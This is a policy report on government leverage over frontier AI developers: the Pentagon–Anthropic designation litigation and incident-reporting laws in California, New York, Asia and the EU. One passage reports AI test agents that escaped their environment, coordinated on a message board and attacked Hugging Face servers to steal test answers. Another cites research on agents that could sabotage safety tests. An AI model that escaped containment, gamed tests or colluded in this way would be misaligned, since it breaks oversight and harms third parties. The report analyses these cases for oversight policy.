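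Court review is probably weakest for this kind of pressure. The June 2026 order sets no criteria for choosing partners, so a rejected company has no rule to cite in a challenge. Export controls, which took Anthropic's models off the market that month, are also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, though a company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional.

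The president's power to convene is the mildest form of pressure. Executives who stay away lose their say in whatever the others agree to, and perhaps some goodwill. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the September accord and faced no known penalty. Courts have nothing to review unless an official backs the invitation with a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress a group's speech by coercing its business partners.

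### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

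In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later testified that Anthropic's executives had wanted the department to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception.

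On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence.

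The formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Pentagon had relied on both laws, so the company had to bring two cases, which ended differently.

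| | 2010 law, federal court in California | 2018 law, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the measures on 26 March | Court refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | No, it is enough that the supplier could restrict the product |
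| Position in November | Ruling in effect | Designation in effect; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim during the case and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first.

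The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the argument about future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but found them irrelevant. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic resolved the problem.

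Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon therefore needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of its contracts, although other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

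### Safety work during the dispute

Anthropic kept working with other parts of the government. Its testing agreement with CAISI continued on renegotiated terms, although other Commerce Department offices had removed Claude from their systems in March. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview by April, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Anthropic later placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

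Safety cooperation can evidently survive a serious conflict over contracts, but it was not fully separate from this one. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for dangerous nuclear conversations, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether these affected the classifier. Judge Lin's injunction then blocked Trump's directive, which may partly explain why some cooperation continued.

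Testing a model with CAISI can make it safer for the public, but some of this work was not safety cooperation. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The agency had reason to continue because it wanted a powerful tool, and Anthropic because it could show that it was not an enemy of the state. Lin cited the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really see the company as an enemy.

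The pressure on Anthropic also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A testing agreement could guard against such interruptions by stating that purchasing disputes do not suspend safety work. Without such a clause, the work depends on whether officials still need the company.

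### What governments need from developers

In September Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed (cited in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). This dependence helps explain why Hegseth considered compelling the company to supply Claude.

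The Pentagon responded by finding other suppliers, as resource dependence theory predicts. By May it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse the new terms but could not make the Pentagon accept its own.

Cyber defence gave Anthropic a stronger position for a while. In June federal agencies were eager to use Mythos but had no guidance from the White House (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview in tests of cyberattack skills. A single developer's lead may last only months, while governments depend on the small group of frontier developers for longer. When the Pentagon left Anthropic, it moved to other developers in that group.

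This gives the group influence over the rules it works under, as when three developers reviewed a draft of the White House's testing framework and Meta's chief executive drafted the September accord. A testing institute that asks developers for too much may also get less from them. Larger budgets and more technical staff would reduce the developers' influence but not end it, since the models would still come from them.

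Governments without a frontier developer of their own are more exposed to losing early access to models. British intelligence services gained access to Mythos Preview through the UK's AI Security Institute in April, but the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Britain cannot offer or withhold business on the Pentagon's scale.

### Whether pressure produces lasting cooperation

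Dominance is supposed to secure cooperation quickly, but only of a narrow and unstable kind. The events of 2026 support parts of this claim.

Government pressure worked quickly in June. Anthropic agreed to the Commerce Department's terms within 18 days of the export controls, and OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February failed, and the size of the threatened loss does not explain the difference. Anthropic refused even though it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least 20 times the value of its Pentagon agreement, which averaged at most $100 million a year.

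The difference in what officials asked for is a better explanation. In June they wanted stronger safeguards and closer work on future releases, which Anthropic already favoured in principle, while in February they wanted it to abandon two limits it considered essential to its purpose. The company may also have expected more help from the courts in February, since it could argue that officials were punishing its speech.

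It also had the means to resist. In November it raised $81.3 billion in a record share listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the listing doesn't prove that a blacklisting does a company little harm. A smaller developer might not have survived until the injunction.

The June terms require Anthropic to look for security risks itself, in addition to the promises on future models and malicious activity, so the charge of narrowness does not fit them well. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), is vague about how much work the terms require. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether Anthropic was complying thoroughly or doing very little.

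There is more reason to expect instability. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic may keep its promises only as long as it believes that threat. Officials can also change course abruptly, as they did between 24 February and 4 March. Still, less than six months have passed since the June terms, too little time to know whether Anthropic will keep to them.

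Public disputes also give a distorted picture of how often pressure works, because companies that give way in private don't file lawsuits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Some vendors may have had none, while others may have decided that objecting was too dangerous.

### Official discretion and the buyer's right to choose

Critics argue that officials can use these powers to punish companies they dislike. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Anthropic similarly argued in its request for a rehearing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk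 Ban*).

OpenAI's treatment adds to the suspicion. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like those Anthropic refused to drop. The wording may differ in ways that matter to the military, so the comparison does not prove favouritism. But Michael's memorandum listed among its reasons for the designation Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which has little to do with whether the company's software is secure.

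The government replies that a buyer may set its own terms. Michael argued on CNBC in November that the military's suppliers cannot rely on Claude if Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, using the administration's name for the Pentagon. This is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

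The argument is much weaker as a defence of Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, or of Trump's order to civilian agencies. Lin held that in these measures the government used its power as a sovereign rather than as a customer. The Justice Department itself told her court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

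Requiring notice and a hearing before a designation would make abuse harder, but would not settle how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning extends. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Every major frontier developer does this to some extent with its own models, and testing institutes encourage it. In principle, one agency could exclude a developer because of a safeguard that another agency asked it to add.

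## Legal duties to disclose and report in the United States and Asia

Writing a reporting duty into law lets developers know the terms before any dispute begins and leaves officials less room to improvise. The law has to define which companies it covers, what they must report, who receives the reports and by when. Someone must also check the reports, and companies that ignore the duty must face a penalty. One weak part can undermine the rest, since even a large fine won't deter companies if officials cannot find out that a report was withheld.

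### A mandate without a statute

President Biden's October 2023 executive order created the first US legal duty for frontier developers to report to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it.

The duty covered companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with tens of billions of parameters that is, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training.

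Companies above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration began to implement the requirement in January 2024, but that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard in their tests. The department therefore might not have been able to compare results from different developers. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

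The duty had lasted less than 15 months. The White House pledge of July 2023, which never had legal force, remained in place after the duty ended. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could restore the duty just as quickly.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

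The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and a company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little could train a model as capable as any on the market and still avoid the heavier duties.

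| What the developer must send | Who must send it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of deployment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Within 15 days of discovery |
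| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

The safety framework covers mostly the same topics as those companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024, and must also explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards. A large developer now breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but it can reduce that risk by promising less. It must publish a justification for any material change, so a weaker framework is open to criticism but not illegal.

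A transparency report from a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that companies can include this information in a system card, a technical document many already publish with new models. The law mostly requires those companies to continue what they already do.

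The summaries on internal use are more novel because they concern models the public may never see. Developers now use their most advanced models inside the company, often to do AI research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that staff review less than 0.01 per cent of what these AI agents do. They warn that a misaligned agent could sabotage safety tests or influence how the company trains its next model.

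Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the relevant clause, under which a large developer sends a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The clause does not prescribe what the assessment should measure, so a company could comply without disclosing how much of its research it has delegated to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report how far they have automated this research.

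### Who checks the reports

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that will help legislators write better rules later. It would do this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify what the companies say about them.

California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file, but it has no inspectors inside the companies to detect unreported incidents. A separate California law of September 2026, SB 813, concerns independent verification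 organisations, which could in time provide some of the missing scrutiny.

For now, disclosure depends a great deal on employees. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose evidence of catastrophic risk, and lets those employees sue if they face retaliation. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. However, "covered employees" includes only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

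The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only large developers face this fine, although the duty to report incidents also covers smaller ones. A false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation. Unlike in a consumer deception case, the attorney general does not have to show that the statement mattered to customers.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

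Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban and reduces the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

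New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. A large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, instead of 15 days. New York is also creating an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning companies about their filings. Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law, and the Carnegie report counts New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired.

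### An incident that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents a cybersecurity test. The agents left the test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

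SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

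LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that the first three items on the list did not apply and that the fourth might, though this was far from clear. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state agency Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

A small change in the facts would produce a very different result. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that its escaped agents have shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, and still have access. Several deadlines start to run because the developer has now lost control of a model and someone has been hurt.

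| Report | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of imminent danger | Police or another public safety agency | 9 a.m. on 2 March |
| New York incident report, if the developer recognises the incident at once | New York State | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| California incident report | Cal OES | 16 March |
| Summary of any new assessment of internal risks | Cal OES | The next quarterly date |

California's incident report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the developer later learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to, under the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.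 Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the annual report Cal OES produces contains only anonymised, aggregated information, so the public might never find out which developer was involved.

The agents behave in much the same way in both cases, and the safeguards fail in the same way, but the state learns of it only if someone is hurt. That is a serious defect in a law designed to gather evidence before a catastrophe, and LawAI makes a similar criticism of how high the threshold is.

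OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. But monitoring helps a government only if the company must also report what it finds, so the amendment would need to be paired with a lower reporting threshold.

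### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates AI much more broadly than SB 53, with rules on labelling AI-generated content and on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Its safety duty applies to the most powerful systems, for which the government set a threshold of 10^26 operations, as in SB 53. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

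The ministry can investigate suspected violations, inspect a company's premises and records, and order it to correct a fault. These powers of verification are stronger than any SB 53 grants in California, but the penalties are far weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum California can seek for a single violation. A developer that neglects its safety duty can be fined only if it then disobeys an order, so it can wait for the order before doing the work. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, which rules out fines before 22 January 2027.

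That delay has a reasonable purpose, because companies needed time to learn what the detailed rules meant. But because of it, conduct in 2026 cannot show how developers respond to the Korean penalties. Any that complied may have done so to stay on good terms with the ministry or because they expected fines later.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, obliges companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. A company that ignores the advice risks its reputation and its relationship with officials, but the act sets no penalties, so in practice the duty is close to voluntary.

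Whether this works probably depends on the company. A Japanese firm that deals with the same ministries on licences, subsidies and contracts has good reason to follow their advice. A frontier developer based in California has much less to lose by ignoring it, unless it sells a lot to the Japanese government. Resource dependence theory would therefore predict that Japan's law has the least effect on the companies with the most capable models. China, by contrast, has binding rules that rely heavily on technical standards.

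### Attempts to override state laws

The US Constitution lets Congress pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with federal rules or by forbidding them without replacing them. Technology groups argue that a different law in each state makes compliance needlessly expensive. This argument is weaker for incident reports, because the state laws are similar and SB 53 lets Cal OES accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. It would be stronger if many states began to require different safety tests.

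Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December 2025 Trump tried to act without Congress, ordering federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that had them. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can’t block states". California's SB 53 took effect within weeks of the order, as planned.

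In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have pre-empted, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, but not most rules on how people use them. Both left and right opposed it. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

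The two sponsors divided the draft into smaller bills. Eleven of them passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill uses the 10^26 threshold again but adds two higher tiers based on spending as well as revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each would owe:

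- Every frontier developer publishes transparency reports and reports critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework and hires an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.

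Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a heavily funded laboratory with few sales, which escapes SB 53's main duties, would fall into the second tier. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising very little. The Act also lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified.

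Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A large developer that sent a report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. If this had been law in June 2026, the department would have had a clear procedure if it thought Anthropic's models posed such a risk, and less excuse for using export controls.

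In exchange, states could not impose new substantive duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A federal duty with auditors is better than three state duties without them, but only if the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, is willing to enforce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

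On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results, report critical incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to independent evaluators. It shares much with the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less power.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with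 the department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

Safety advocates objected to almost every part of this bargain. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that the draft did too little to protect the public, and advocacy groups warned of lenient evaluators, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected to the timing, arguing that a company founded to promote safety was offering less than a compromise bill from the summer while a Republican Congress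 could still pass it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was more favorable. He thought the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other frontier developers' proposals, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. He thought this might be because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers most easily. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the supply chain designation and the export controls. But getting a court order takes time, so requiring one to protect developers from hostile officials would also slow down honest officials in an emergency.

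Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded on 18 October in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that the company would rewrite the pre-emption clause to match. States would, for example, keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out the least demanding evaluator. Mowshowitz replied that the draft had not been a very strong standard. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, attacked the draft as too broad, warning that its definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

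### The new Congress

The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the negotiations because Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening the state laws, will control both chambers from January. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

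A federal minimum of this kind would keep SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force wherever they are stricter, but companies would not get a single set of rules, which is much of what they hoped to gain from a federal law. The bill may therefore lose Republican votes, and Trump may be less likely to sign it.

Other proposals go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in several of these areas but describes the scope and timing of any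 law as uncertain under divided government.

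## The European Union's legal duties and voluntary code

The European Union already has several of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would give the US government, including the power to take a frontier model off the market. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet them.

### Duties for general-purpose models

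The Act applies to "providers", the companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its rules for general-purpose models extend well beyond frontier developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

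Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the company's revenue makes no difference. The provider of such a model must:

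- evaluate it, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act does not specify how many days count as undue delay or what level of risk is too high.

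The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and then only for newer models. In August 2027, its enforcement powers will extend to models that were on the market before August 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on.

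### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can then order a provider to correct a fault, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far more than California could seek for a violation. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with revenue below €500 million. It can be severe for them, since a company with revenue of €100 million could lose 15 per cent of it.

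Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could be more damaging than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also describes an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. The tool is open to far more people than SB 53's whistleblower protection covers.

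The office has few staff to use these powers: its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the office is supported by a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But outside advisers cannot replace full-time evaluators when several developers release new models in the same month.

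### How experts, developers and civil society drafted the code

Negotiators added the idea of a code of practice for general-purpose models in the final talks on the Act. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states had proposed one. The AI Office then ran the drafting process and appointed 13 independent experts to write the text. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

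Participants commented on three drafts between late 2024 and spring 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Some extra contact was reasonable, because only developers could explain how a proposed test would work on an unreleased model. But the workshops also let developers argue against costly requirements without their critics present.

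The experts published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties took effect. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules under *Article 56* of the Act, so developers had a reason to help finish a text they could influence. The experts also had reason to keep the code acceptable to developers, because it would have been of little use if no frontier developer signed it.

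The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

### The safety and security chapter

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk, and it takes a developer through the following steps:

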